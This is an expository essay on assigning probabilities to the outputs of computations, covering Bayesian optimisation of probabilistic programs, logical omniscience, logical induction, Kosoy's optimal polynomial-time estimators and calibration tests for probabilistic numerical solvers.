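A referee for the paper by Rainforth and colleagues objected that expected improvement handles noise very badly. The formula assumes that a run reveals the exact value. For the candidate with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, it gives an expected gain of 3.96 over a best value known to be exactly 60. If runs have noise with a standard deviation of 20, the shift in the estimate after one run has a standard deviation of only about 14, and the expected gain falls to 2.0. BOPP deals with part of the problem by reporting the tested setting with the highest predicted mean, so one lucky estimate is less likely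 to determine the result.

Taking logarithms of noisy estimates biases the results downward. If an estimate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true probability, the estimate is right on average, but its natural logarithm is too low by 0.14 on average. Settings with noisier estimates therefore look worse than they are. More random draws per trial reduce this bias but make each trial longer.

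### What the experiments found

In the house experiment, BOPP started from five random divisions of the power and ran for 100 iterations. The resulting temperatures were more even than with equal shares or the best of the five random divisions. The experiment shows that BOPP works on a real simulator, but does not compare it with another optimiser.

The numbers are clearer in a test on the Iris data, which record four measurements for each of 150 flowers. The model sorts the flowers into at most ten clusters. BOPP tuned two of the model's parameters: α, which controls how evenly the flowers spread over the clusters, and ν, which affects the clusters' shapes. Each evaluation used 1,000 random simulations, called particles.

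| Stage | ν | α | Best log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random points | 31 | 60 | −456.3 |
| 10 optimisation steps later | 9.2 | 0.8 | −364.2 |
| 50 evaluations in all | 16 | 0.2 | −352.5 |

The scale is logarithmic, so even the last gain of 11.7, which is small next to the first, means that the data became about 120,000 times more probable. However, these figures come from one run, and nobody reported the result of trying 50 random points instead.

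Rainforth and colleagues also used BOPP as a plain optimiser and compared it with three established packages, SMAC, Spearmint and TPE. Averaged over 100 runs, it had much lower error than SMAC and TPE on two standard continuous functions, and it did better than Spearmint on problems with discrete settings. It matched Spearmint on one function and SMAC on one tuning task, where both had errors of zero to the precision given. The same referee found the competitors' flat error lines suspicious. According to the published caption, these lines mark final errors quoted from a 2013 study, so they don't show a lack of progress. The researchers therefore didn't rerun the packages under their own conditions.

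Two further experiments tested the task BOPP was built for. In the first, BOPP had to recover two constants in the equations of a chaotic system from 500 noisy observations, while averaging over the system's hidden path. Such a path is fully determined but extremely sensitive to its starting point. The second experiment used a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects each observation. BOPP had to find how many states there were, from one to five, along with numbers that fix the states' average outputs. The true number of states was three.

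Across 100 runs of each experiment, BOPP outperformed two versions of particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes new settings at random and has no surrogate. That method is designed to sample from a distribution, not to find a maximum, so it is a fairly weak baseline. Another referee had asked how BOPP compared in time and quality with a solution coded by hand for one problem, but the published experiments don't show this.

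Garrabrant and colleagues cited an early version, a short workshop paper from 2015, in which Rainforth and colleagues proposed turning "sample" statements into "observe" statements. They tested a MATLAB prototype only on the chaotic system, comparing it with simulated annealing and gradient descent. The prototype came close to the best answer in all 20 tests, each limited to 100 evaluations. They had no working method for handling a program's hidden constraints and only a suggestion for handling unlimited ranges. The full paper added the program that generates valid candidates, the prior mean that limits the search, and most of the experiments.

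### When the model is wrong

A surrogate is meant to reduce the number of program runs, but an inaccurate one can waste them. One referee described a problem from his own work in which the useful region covered about 1% of the search area and the probability was negligible everywhere else. A few scattered runs would all return similar low values, so the surrogate would not direct later runs toward the peak. BOPP did find two peaks far from where its prior predicted, within 50 evaluations, but that test had only one variable.

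*ProBO* (Neiswanger, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of misfit and a remedy. BOPP uses a Gaussian process to model a probabilistic program, whereas ProBO uses a probabilistic program to model some other expensive system. The user can write any model that can generate possible outputs. ProBO draws many outputs for each candidate and averages their improvements.

One task was to tune a neural network when any training run longer than 60 seconds returned a fixed accuracy of 30%. The sudden drop at the time limit distorted the estimates of a plain Gaussian process's settings, even in the region where training finished. The replacement model learns where timeouts happen and fits the two regions separately. In another test, some results were random junk. A plain Gaussian process did as well as a model that could detect outliers when 1% of the results were junk, but only the model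 that could detect outliers got close to the best value when 33% were.

The usual reply to the objection is to average over many versions of the surrogate. A standard package picks the most plausible correlation length and treats it as known, whereas BOPP draws many plausible values and averages the expected improvement over them. The engineer can do this by hand with two versions, one with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and one with 0.92. After the run that returned 60, the first version predicts 50 ± 20 for the neighbour and the second predicts 58 ± 9.8. If she gives them equal weight and the neighbour then returns 30, Bayes' rule raises the first version's weight to about 95% and lowers that of the second, overconfident version to about 5%.

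In *Work While They Sleep*, Sutter, Comas-Leon and colleagues (2026) compared a single best estimate with averaging on 15 standard functions and three sets of laboratory measurements, using the same type of surrogate and the same scoring rule. On the laboratory data, with 50 steps per search, averaging reached good results sooner and varied less between repetitions. On the standard functions, it was often faster but sometimes made no difference.

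Averaging takes extra computing, which usually delays the next experiment. Sutter and colleagues avoid most of the delay by drawing the versions while the current experiment is running. When the result arrives, they only have to reweight them, as in the engineer's example. With a neural-network surrogate, the wait between experiments reached 24 minutes under ordinary averaging but stayed below 3 seconds with their method. The method is less reliable when a surprising result leaves most of the weight on a few versions, and it saves little time if the experiment is quick.

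Averaging should help most when there are few runs, as is nearly always the case with expensive programs. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that it can give better-calibrated prediction intervals in that case. But averaging helps only if one of the versions is roughly right. Every version of an ordinary Gaussian process is equally smooth everywhere, so no mixture of them describes a sudden timeout well. Averaging therefore answers the objection when the doubt is about the surrogate's settings, but not when the whole family of models is unsuitable.

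A misspecified surrogate can do more harm when the user cares about bad outcomes, like the owner of the erratically heated house. She might maximise the average result over the worst 10% of mornings, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) warns that such a surrogate can misstate this risk and lead to unsafe decisions. The paper offers a method with a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the right settings in advance.

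### Using more of what is known

A user who knows something about the program can build that knowledge into the surrogate. *Bayesian Optimization under Uncertainty for Training a Scale Parameter in Stochastic Models* (2025) does this for an objective whose formula is known except for one random quantity. It models that quantity and derives the objective from it, whereas a generic Gaussian process would have to learn the whole objective from runs of the program.

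For some programs, software can find the best setting exactly, without a surrogate. *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation* (Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen, 2025) describes a method that translates a program into a compact diagram that shares repeated parts. A computer can use the diagram to quickly calculate an upper limit on how good a partly specified choice could turn out, and discard choices whose limit is below the best one found. The answer is certain, so the user needs no probabilities about what the search will find. The method requires discrete variables and loops with a fixed limit, so it can't be used for the house, which involves continuous sunlight and an external simulator. The task is also NP-hard, and so probably impossible to solve quickly in every case, even for a computer that could evaluate any single choice instantly.

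Much of what engineers know is in manuals and notes, which are hard to turn into a covariance function. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, gave a language model control of a Gaussian process optimiser. Their agent, Sara, can query the surrogate, change the search range or the scoring rule, and override the optimiser's suggested setting. They describe its choices as a metalevel decision problem, following Hay and colleagues.

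The researchers first withheld any description of the problem and disguised the test functions, because language models could guess the textbook answers immediately. Sara then did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimisation package. Methods that used a language model without a Gaussian process did much worse, sometimes worse than random search. When the researchers provided a written description of a neural network tuning task, Sara started from much better settings, but Ax had nearly caught up by the end. A head start like this helps most when only a few runs are possible.

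## The view that every statement about a computation needs a probability

Bayesian optimisation needs probabilities only for claims about how high a program's output will be at a given setting, but people ask many other questions about programs. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues mention claims that a computation will halt and produce a number larger than 7, that it will use less memory than another, or that an operating system's scheduler will not deadlock. They imagine a reasoner who wants to know whether a method taking on the order of n² steps will beat one taking n log n steps on a particular dataset, without running both.

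To sort a list, insertion sort moves each item back past every larger item in front of it, so it takes about n steps plus one more for every pair of items that starts in the wrong order. Merge sort takes about n log₂ n steps whatever the order. For 1,000 items, merge sort needs about 10,000 steps, while insertion sort can need about 500,000. But insertion sort is faster if fewer than about 1.8% of the pairs are in the wrong order. If a reasoner starts with a uniform prior over the share of wrongly ordered pairs, then checks 100 random pairs and finds them all in the right order, she should assign an 84% probability to insertion sort being faster.

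She got this figure by combining a sample with a fact about the code, that each wrongly ordered pair adds a step. A black-box model can't represent this fact, but logic can express it, along with any other precise claim about a program. The argument for a general theory is that if one system assigns probabilities to all such claims, anything a reasoner knows about the code can affect her beliefs about the output. For instance, a program can't return both 0 and 1 on the same input, so her probabilities for those two outputs should add up to at most 1, even if she can't run the program.

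### Coherence and the output of a halting program

Logicians already had a standard for probabilities over sentences. Choose a formal theory T that can describe computations, such as Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A function P that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent if it meets two conditions:

1. P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ.
2. P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

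These conditions rule out any uncertainty about a program that halts. If a program stops after a million steps, the sequence of its million states, each following from the one before by the program's rules, amounts to a proof of its output. So T proves the true statement about the output, and P must give it probability 1. The reasoner with the two sorting methods would have to be certain of the winner before looking at the list.

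The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of complete and consistent assignments of truth values to all sentences. P can give a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only to a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Coherent probabilities therefore allow doubt only about questions that no finite computation settles, which excludes any question that someone could answer by running a program.

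### Philosophers on logical omniscience

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, traces it back at least to a 1950 book by I. J. Good. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, Ian Hacking proposed that a person need not treat B as at least as probable as A until she knows that A implies B. She may therefore be unsure of a digit of π, but until she finds a proof, she may assign almost any probability to a given value of that digit.

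Hacking also had to deal with Bruno de Finetti's argument for the ordinary laws of probability, which was the main one. De Finetti had argued that a rational person never accepts a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But suppose someone thinks a distant digit of π has a 10% chance of being a 7, and will buy or sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can always choose the winning side. As Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, anyone who is ignorant of a logical fact that the bookmaker knows is therefore irrational by de Finetti's standard. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker standard.

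Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through an example from the history of science. By 1915, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. That year Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Yet under Bayes' rule, evidence that is already certain cannot raise a theory's probability. Garber answered that physicists had learned something new, the logical fact that the theory implies the shift. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 10%. Before doing the calculation, she thinks it has a 50% chance of producing the observed shift if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. When it does, her probability for the theory rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. She can make this update only if she was allowed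 to be uncertain about the result of the calculation.

Richard Pettigrew returned to Hacking's idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2021). He gave rules for the beliefs of a person who doesn't know every logical fact, and for revising those beliefs when she learns one. He required logical omniscience only of ideal reasoners with no limits on computing or memory.

### How close a computer can come

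Coherent probabilities are also impossible to compute. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning. Its language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

They first examine a system that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. Alfred Tarski had shown that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A formula that defined Gaifman and Snir's probabilities would pick out exactly those sentences, because they are the ones with probability 1. So no formula can define the probabilities, and no program can compute them.

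Mercier and colleagues then require probability 1 only for theorems, as in the definition of coherence above. This helps, but a program still can't compute such probabilities. If it could, it could also go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero, since at least one of the two choices always does. The accepted sentences would form a computable set of axioms that is consistent and settles every question in arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

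The best available probabilities are computable only in the limit. A program can print guesses for each sentence that converge to the right value, but it can't compute how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider this almost worthless in practice. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates approach it.

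### Noticing patterns before the proofs arrive

A program M gives sentence φ the probability Mₙ(φ) at stage n of its work. A usable theory has to constrain these probabilities as well as their limit. If it only required the limit to be coherent, M could give absurd probabilities to a claim about a computation until the computation finished, then switch to 0 or 1.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues add a requirement about sequences of sentences. They call a sequence φ₁, φ₂, … quickly computable if some program writes out its sentences in order and reaches φₙ in a time that is polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, up to a constant. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction:

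1. The probability of a contradiction tends to zero: Mₙ(⊥) → 0.
2. If a sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1.

It follows that if a fast program generates only theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, the probability Mₙ(φₙ) that M assigns to the nth theorem at step n tends to 1. To prove this, let ψₙ and χₙ both be ⊥. Since φₙ is a theorem and ⊥ is refutable, T proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true. The condition on sums then gives Mₙ(φₙ) + 2Mₙ(⊥) → 1. But Mₙ(⊥) → 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) → 1.

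This holds however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write, and running the program would prove it for any particular n. So as n grows, the probability that Mₙ assigns to the nth sentence by stage n approaches 1, even though finishing the run might take far longer.

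The theorem doesn't give the output itself. The sentences "on input n, the program returns yₙ" can be computed quickly only if some fast method already finds each yₙ. If such a method exists, M will come to assign high probability to its answers. Otherwise, the theorem gives only the range from 0 to 2.

By similar arguments, if a fast program lists pairs of sentences that T proves equivalent, M eventually gives the two sentences in each pair nearly equal probabilities. The limit is also coherent, because a fast program can list one sentence over and over forever.

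### An algorithm that samples programs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductively coherent program exists by adapting an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski, one of the co-authors. Stage n works roughly as follows:

1. Accept the first n axioms of T.
2. Write about 2ⁿ programs by tossing coins for their bits, run each for 2ⁿ steps, and read its output as a list of claims.
3. Take the programs in order. Accept all of a program's claims if they pass a consistency test together with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discard them. The test includes a search for contradictions with proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols.
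4. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability, over all the coin tosses, that φ ends up among the accepted claims.

Short programs turn up more often, so simple patterns get more weight. If a program that lists true sentences is 20 bits long, each random program has about a one in a million chance of beginning with those bits. The chance that at least one sample begins with them is 63% at stage 20 and 99.97% by stage 23. A program that makes false claims may come earlier in the order and block the true ones, but only until n is large enough for the search to find its contradictions.

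The algorithm shows little more than that the definition can be satisfied. At stage 5 it already uses about 32 programs of 32 bits each, or about 1,000 coin tosses, which have more than 10³⁰⁰ possible outcomes. The conditions limit the stage at which M must detect a pattern, but not how long each stage takes.

Garrabrant and colleagues also point out a gap in the definition, which doesn't require M to give a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7. The ten digits exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to about 1, but M could put 50% on the 7 and share the rest among the others. More generally, if a program returns an error on one input in ten and no fast method predicts which, a sensible reasoner would give an error a 10% probability. Inductive coherence depends only on what is provable about the claims, not on how often similar claims have turned out to be true.

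### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction*, which appeared later in 2016, closed this gap by returning to the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for a share that is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and must buy or sell at that price, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

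A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, and it is efficient if its computing time on day n is polynomial in n. Each day, it has one possible net worth for every assignment of truth values that simple Boolean logic can't yet rule out from the proved sentences. The trader exploits the market if these possible net worths, taken across all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them. This is the weaker standard that Hacking and Eells had asked for, since it excludes bookmakers who win only by doing enormous calculations.

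Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of φ and ψ holds, while their shares sell for 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are certain to be worth at least $10. A logical inductor's prices can't stay at these levels, because a trader could then repeat the purchase indefinitely.

The same reasoning shows that prices come to match long-run frequencies. Suppose 10% of the claims in a sequence are true, and no efficient method of choosing among them, even one that uses market prices, finds a group with a different long-run rate. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom. If the market kept pricing these claims at 7 cents, a trader could buy them and gain an average of 3 cents a share, holding only one unsettled share at a time to limit the risk. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

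The claims about π have to concern digits at positions that grow extremely fast with n, because a trader could compute the nth digit itself by day n in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which soon produces numbers too large to write out, and they assume without proof that nobody can efficiently predict the digits at those positions.

They also give an algorithm that produces such prices. On day n, it adds another trader to a pool, gives every trader a fixed budget, and gives less weight to traders later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the pool's combined trade can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be, so the pool's total gain never reaches a dollar. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the pool could too, so no trader can. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's trades must vary continuously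 with the prices. Without this rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction so that a computer can produce the probabilities and no efficient trader can exploit them. They then proved that ten other properties follow, including coherence in the limit and well-founded trust in the reasoner's own later beliefs. That so much follows from the one condition against exploitation is the best evidence that it captures something about good reasoning. But the algorithm gives little insight into individual judgements. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that its way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent".

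### Does every sentence need one?

Kosoy doubts that every sentence has a meaningful probability. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet about a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend claims that the number is composite and offers odds of ten to one. About one number in sixteen near that size is prime. This number is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 24% (22% with Kosoy's rounding), so the bet is worth taking. The number is actually 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.

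Anyone can settle this bet in a known amount of time. Kosoy contrasts it with the claim that no odd number is perfect. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. A single counterexample would refute the claim, but checking numbers one by one can never confirm it. A bet could pay out on a proof instead, but the gambler would then have to trust the proof's axioms and wait an unknown length of time. Some statements in set theory can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms.

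Kosoy therefore assigns probabilities to classes of questions with a known frequency of occurrence. For each size k, let x be a question drawn from a distribution Dₖ, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than one over any power of k. No fast program can have a noticeably smaller average squared error.

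This rules out predictable mistakes. Suppose P gives a probability of 30% on a tenth of the questions, but the correct answer is yes for half of them. A rival that gives 50% on those questions and matches P on the rest would lower the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. If the gap persisted as k grew, P wouldn't be optimal. Kosoy also proves approximate versions of the rules for adding probabilities, for conditional probabilities and, in certain cases, for multiplying the probabilities of independent events.

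In cryptography, a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, some of them hide a bit of their input so well that no fast program can guess it from the output noticeably better than chance. The best probability a fast program can assign to either value of that bit is then one half, even when the output determines the bit.

Finding an optimal estimator is usually difficult because it requires proving that no fast program does better. Kosoy gives a general construction that meets a looser definition of optimality. It applies to problems where a program can quickly generate example questions, together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator runs every program up to l bits long on l⁴ examples and uses the program with the smallest squared error. For l = 20, that means running about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples each,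 or more than 300 billion runs, and almost no useful program fits in 20 bits.

Other researchers have tried to extend betting to the statements that Kosoy leaves out. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that logical induction doesn't use the connection between the claim that a particular number has a property and the claim that some number has it. They add that it depends on a chosen set of axioms and gives no reason to trust those axioms.

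They replace the share with a game. For the claim that some input makes a program run forever, the holder of the bet names a finite set of inputs, and her opponent names a finite set of running times. The bet pays a dollar if, for one of her inputs, the program is still running at all of those times. The price of the bet is what people would pay to play. This price need not equal anyone's probability that the claim is true, so the game lets people bet on such claims without necessarily assigning them probabilities.

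Someone deciding whether to run an expensive computation usually needs probabilities only for questions that a run would settle in a finite time, such as which sorting method finishes first or what a climate model will report. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that ordinary prediction markets already handle such questions.

### What the theorems guarantee about one program

The general theories fit their own main example badly, because they count as fast the computation that the reasoner hoped to avoid. Running both sorting methods on a list of n items takes at most about n² steps, which is polynomial, so a program can write down the true winner for each list in turn and still count as fast. Inductive coherence then guarantees that M will come to assign these statements high probability, but the program had to run both methods on every list to write them down. An efficient trader or one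 of Kosoy's estimators can also run both methods.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't depend on polynomial time. If the market allowed only traders whose computing time grows in proportion to n, answering the sorting question would again require a real forecast, but the market would lack some of the properties they proved.

The guarantees also apply only as n grows without limit, while a person with one simulation to run has a single program and a single input. A logical inductor can assign arbitrary prices for the first billion days and still meet the definition, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a trader's profits are unlimited. So under the definition, a probability of 10% on a particular day is no better than 90%.

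No one can solve this problem by calculating how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach a dollar. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. A program could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also looking for a price that breaks the rule. If the sentence is a theorem, the program will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar, so it will eventually break the rule for a small enough margin. The program would therefore decide what is provable in arithmetic, which is impossible. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limits without rates therefore also applies to logical induction, which they don't discuss.

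Computing time is a further obstacle. By stage 1,000, the inductively coherent algorithm samples about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, while insertion sort needs at most about half a million steps for a list of 1,000 items. Logical induction takes far longer to run than the traders it must withstand, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". It also has no way to focus on the question someone needs answered, or to choose what to compute next, which was the whole purpose of Hay and Russell's work. The 2016 paper therefore provides no method for the three lines of research it cited as motivation.

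### A definition of good reasoning

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weights every computable hypothesis about a sequence by its simplicity. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, but many practical programs also consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity. A definition can show what an algorithm should achieve before anyone knows how to build a fast one.

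The reply succeeds against the objection from logical omniscience. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can be unsure of provable or refutable claims, revise probabilities as proofs arrive, and still meet a precise standard of rationality. So people who put a Gaussian process over a program's outputs are not making a mistake merely because those outputs are already determined.

It works less well as guidance. Someone who asks whether 84% is the right probability for insertion sort wants a standard for this list and this amount of computing. A condition on the infinite future doesn't provide one. Kosoy's definition comes closer because it compares a program with its rivals by average error over a class of problems, but it too allows a margin of error that matters less only as the problems grow.

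Theorists can use the definition as it stands. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes programs that read one another's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. A program facing unfamiliar code may have to act before it finds a proof either way, and Levine suggests logical induction as a precise account of how its confidence should change in the meantime. For practical forecasting, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 testing a market limited to a narrow subject and very fast traders, with approximate prices found by standard optimisation methods. They left open whether it would learn useful logical patterns.

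## Whether these probabilities can be checked against results

Checking whether 84% was the right probability that insertion sort would be faster requires running both sorting methods on many lists, not just one, and recording the results. Someone has to decide which lists to include.

This decision can completely change the verdict. The reasoner started from a uniform prior over the share of wrongly ordered pairs, then checked 100 random pairs and found them all in the right order. The table covers only lists that pass the same check, so she gives 84% for each one.

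| Where the lists come from | How often insertion sort is faster |
|---|---|
| Every share of wrongly ordered pairs is equally likely | 84% |
| Half the lists are already sorted and the rest are as above | 99.8% |
| Every list has 3% of its pairs in the wrong order | 0% |

### A state of knowledge or a track record

One reply is that 84% describes what one person knew about one list, not a class of lists. On this view, the figure is correct if she started from beliefs she actually held and updated them properly. Hennig and colleagues interpret probabilities for numerical problems in this way. The reply is strongest for questions that belong to no natural class. Nobody had a set of problems like the Riemann hypothesis on which to test forecasts, but mathematicians still had to decide whether to work on it for years.

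The rival view is that a probability deserves trust only if it matches results over a stated distribution of problems. Even when each problem has a fixed answer, the answers can have frequencies across many problems. Paul Erdős and Mark Kac proved that the number of distinct prime factors is approximately normally distributed across all whole numbers up to a large limit. Numbers with about a hundred digits have between five and six distinct prime factors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. Hennig and his co-authors point out that this statement is precise and doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

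Checking these probabilities requires a range of different problems. The usual frequentist test keeps the unknown quantity fixed, collects new data many times and counts how often the resulting interval contains the truth. An exact computation returns the same data every time, so on any one problem the interval contains the truth either always or never. No finite record can test the guarantees of logical induction, because they concern an endless sequence of questions.

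The two views agree if the problems really come from the prior and the model of the data is correct. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2022) shows that Bayesian updating is calibrated under these conditions. So a Bayesian who believes her prior should also expect her 84% claims to come true 84% of the time. If they don't, her prior describes her problems badly. If a programmer chose the prior for convenience, as Owen complained, it doesn't describe anyone's state of knowledge, and only a track record can justify it.

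### Strong calibration and how to test it

Cockayne and his colleagues call their standard strong calibration. Let θ be the unknown answer and μ₀ the prior over it. The method takes data y, such as a few function values, and returns a probability distribution for θ. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, so F(θ) is the probability it assigns to values below the true answer. The method is strongly calibrated if F(θ) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when θ is drawn from μ₀ and y is then generated from θ. If the answer consists of many numbers, the same must hold for every suitable one-number summary of it, such as a single component.

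The test follows directly from the definition:

1. Draw a true answer from the prior.
2. Generate the data that the method would see for that answer.
3. Run the method and get its stated distribution.
4. Record the share of that distribution below the true answer.
5. Repeat for many answers and check whether the recorded shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In a small example from the same paper, θ has a standard normal prior, and y is θ plus an independent standard normal error. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. This posterior is calibrated because θ − y/2 is half of θ minus half of the error in y, so its variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which matches the posterior variance. The table applies the test to four problems, and to two altered methods that keep the mean but change the variance to 1/4 or 1.

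| True answer | Data y | Stated mean | Share below, variance 1/2 | Share below, variance 1/4 | Share below, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Over thousands of problems, a histogram of the shares would be flat for the calibrated method. It would be high near 0 and 1 for the overconfident method, which has variance 1/4, and high in the middle for the underconfident one.

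An easier test takes one random draw from each distribution the method produces and checks whether the draws, pooled over many problems, look like the prior. A badly wrong method can pass this test. If a sign error makes the method give a mean of −y/2 instead of y/2, the pooled draws still match the prior exactly, even though every estimate moves in the wrong direction.

Cockayne and colleagues ran both tests on five probabilistic solvers for differential equations. They drew 100 sets of coefficients for a predator-prey model, then compared the solvers' distributions for the two populations at the final time with accurate answers. Four solvers clearly failed the strong test for both populations, and the fifth failed it for one. Some were overconfident and others underconfident. All five passed the easier test.

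The solvers used default priors that had little to do with predators and prey. The most successful solver searched exhaustively for the best settings of its prior, which can take more computing. The researchers tried only one configuration of each solver, so they draw no general conclusions about the five solvers. But the result shows that a Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee that a solver will be calibrated on problems someone else chose.

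### How many problems a test needs

LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, measured how often a check would catch a miscalibrated method. The method tested was a filter that tracks a weight on a spring and assumes, wrongly, that the spring's pull is proportional to its stretch. When the assumption was moderately wrong, the check found strong evidence of miscalibration in 9% of trials with 20 observations, 64% with 200, and 98% with 2,000. When the assumption was right, the check almost never flagged the filter.

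Checking these probabilities against results can take a long time, because every test problem needs a true answer, which requires running the full computation the probabilities were meant to replace. If one run takes a day, 200 problems run one after another take more than six months. Testing on smaller problems is faster, but then the user has to assume that the method behaves the same way on large ones.

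But a user may not need exact calibration. LeDuc also describes a test that tolerates small errors, for instance up to 5 percentage points for a 50% interval and about 2 for a 95% interval. A user who worries only about overconfidence can test for that alone.

### A smooth prior on a rough function

When Hennig and colleagues integrated a jagged function, a very smooth prior made the stated error far too small. An example with two evaluations shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere, and the values at two neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9. Both a jagged prior and a smooth one can fit this description. They then give the same probability to any pair of values observed at those points, so the two observations can't show which prior is right.

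Halfway between the points, the standard deviation is 0.23 under the prior in which correlation falls exponentially with distance, which makes the function jagged. It is only 0.037 under the prior in which correlation falls exponentially with the square of the distance, which makes the function very smooth. If the function is actually jagged, the smooth prior's 95% interval contains the true value only about 25% of the time.

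More evaluations can distinguish between the two priors, because values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.81 under the jagged prior and 0.66 under the smooth one.

### Search directions that depend on the answer

The conjugate gradient method is a standard way to solve a large linear system Ax = b. At each step it picks a search direction and improves its estimate of x along that direction. *A Bayesian Conjugate Gradient Method* (2018) introduced a probabilistic version called BayesCG. It starts with a normal prior over x, and each step conditions on one weighted sum of the equations, with weights taken from the search direction. If the prior covariance is the inverse of A, the posterior mean equals the conjugate gradient estimate.

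The stated uncertainty is the wrong size because the formula for the posterior assumes the search directions were fixed in advance, when they actually depend on the unknown solution x. The first direction, for example, is b − Ax₀, where x₀ is the starting guess and b = Ax.

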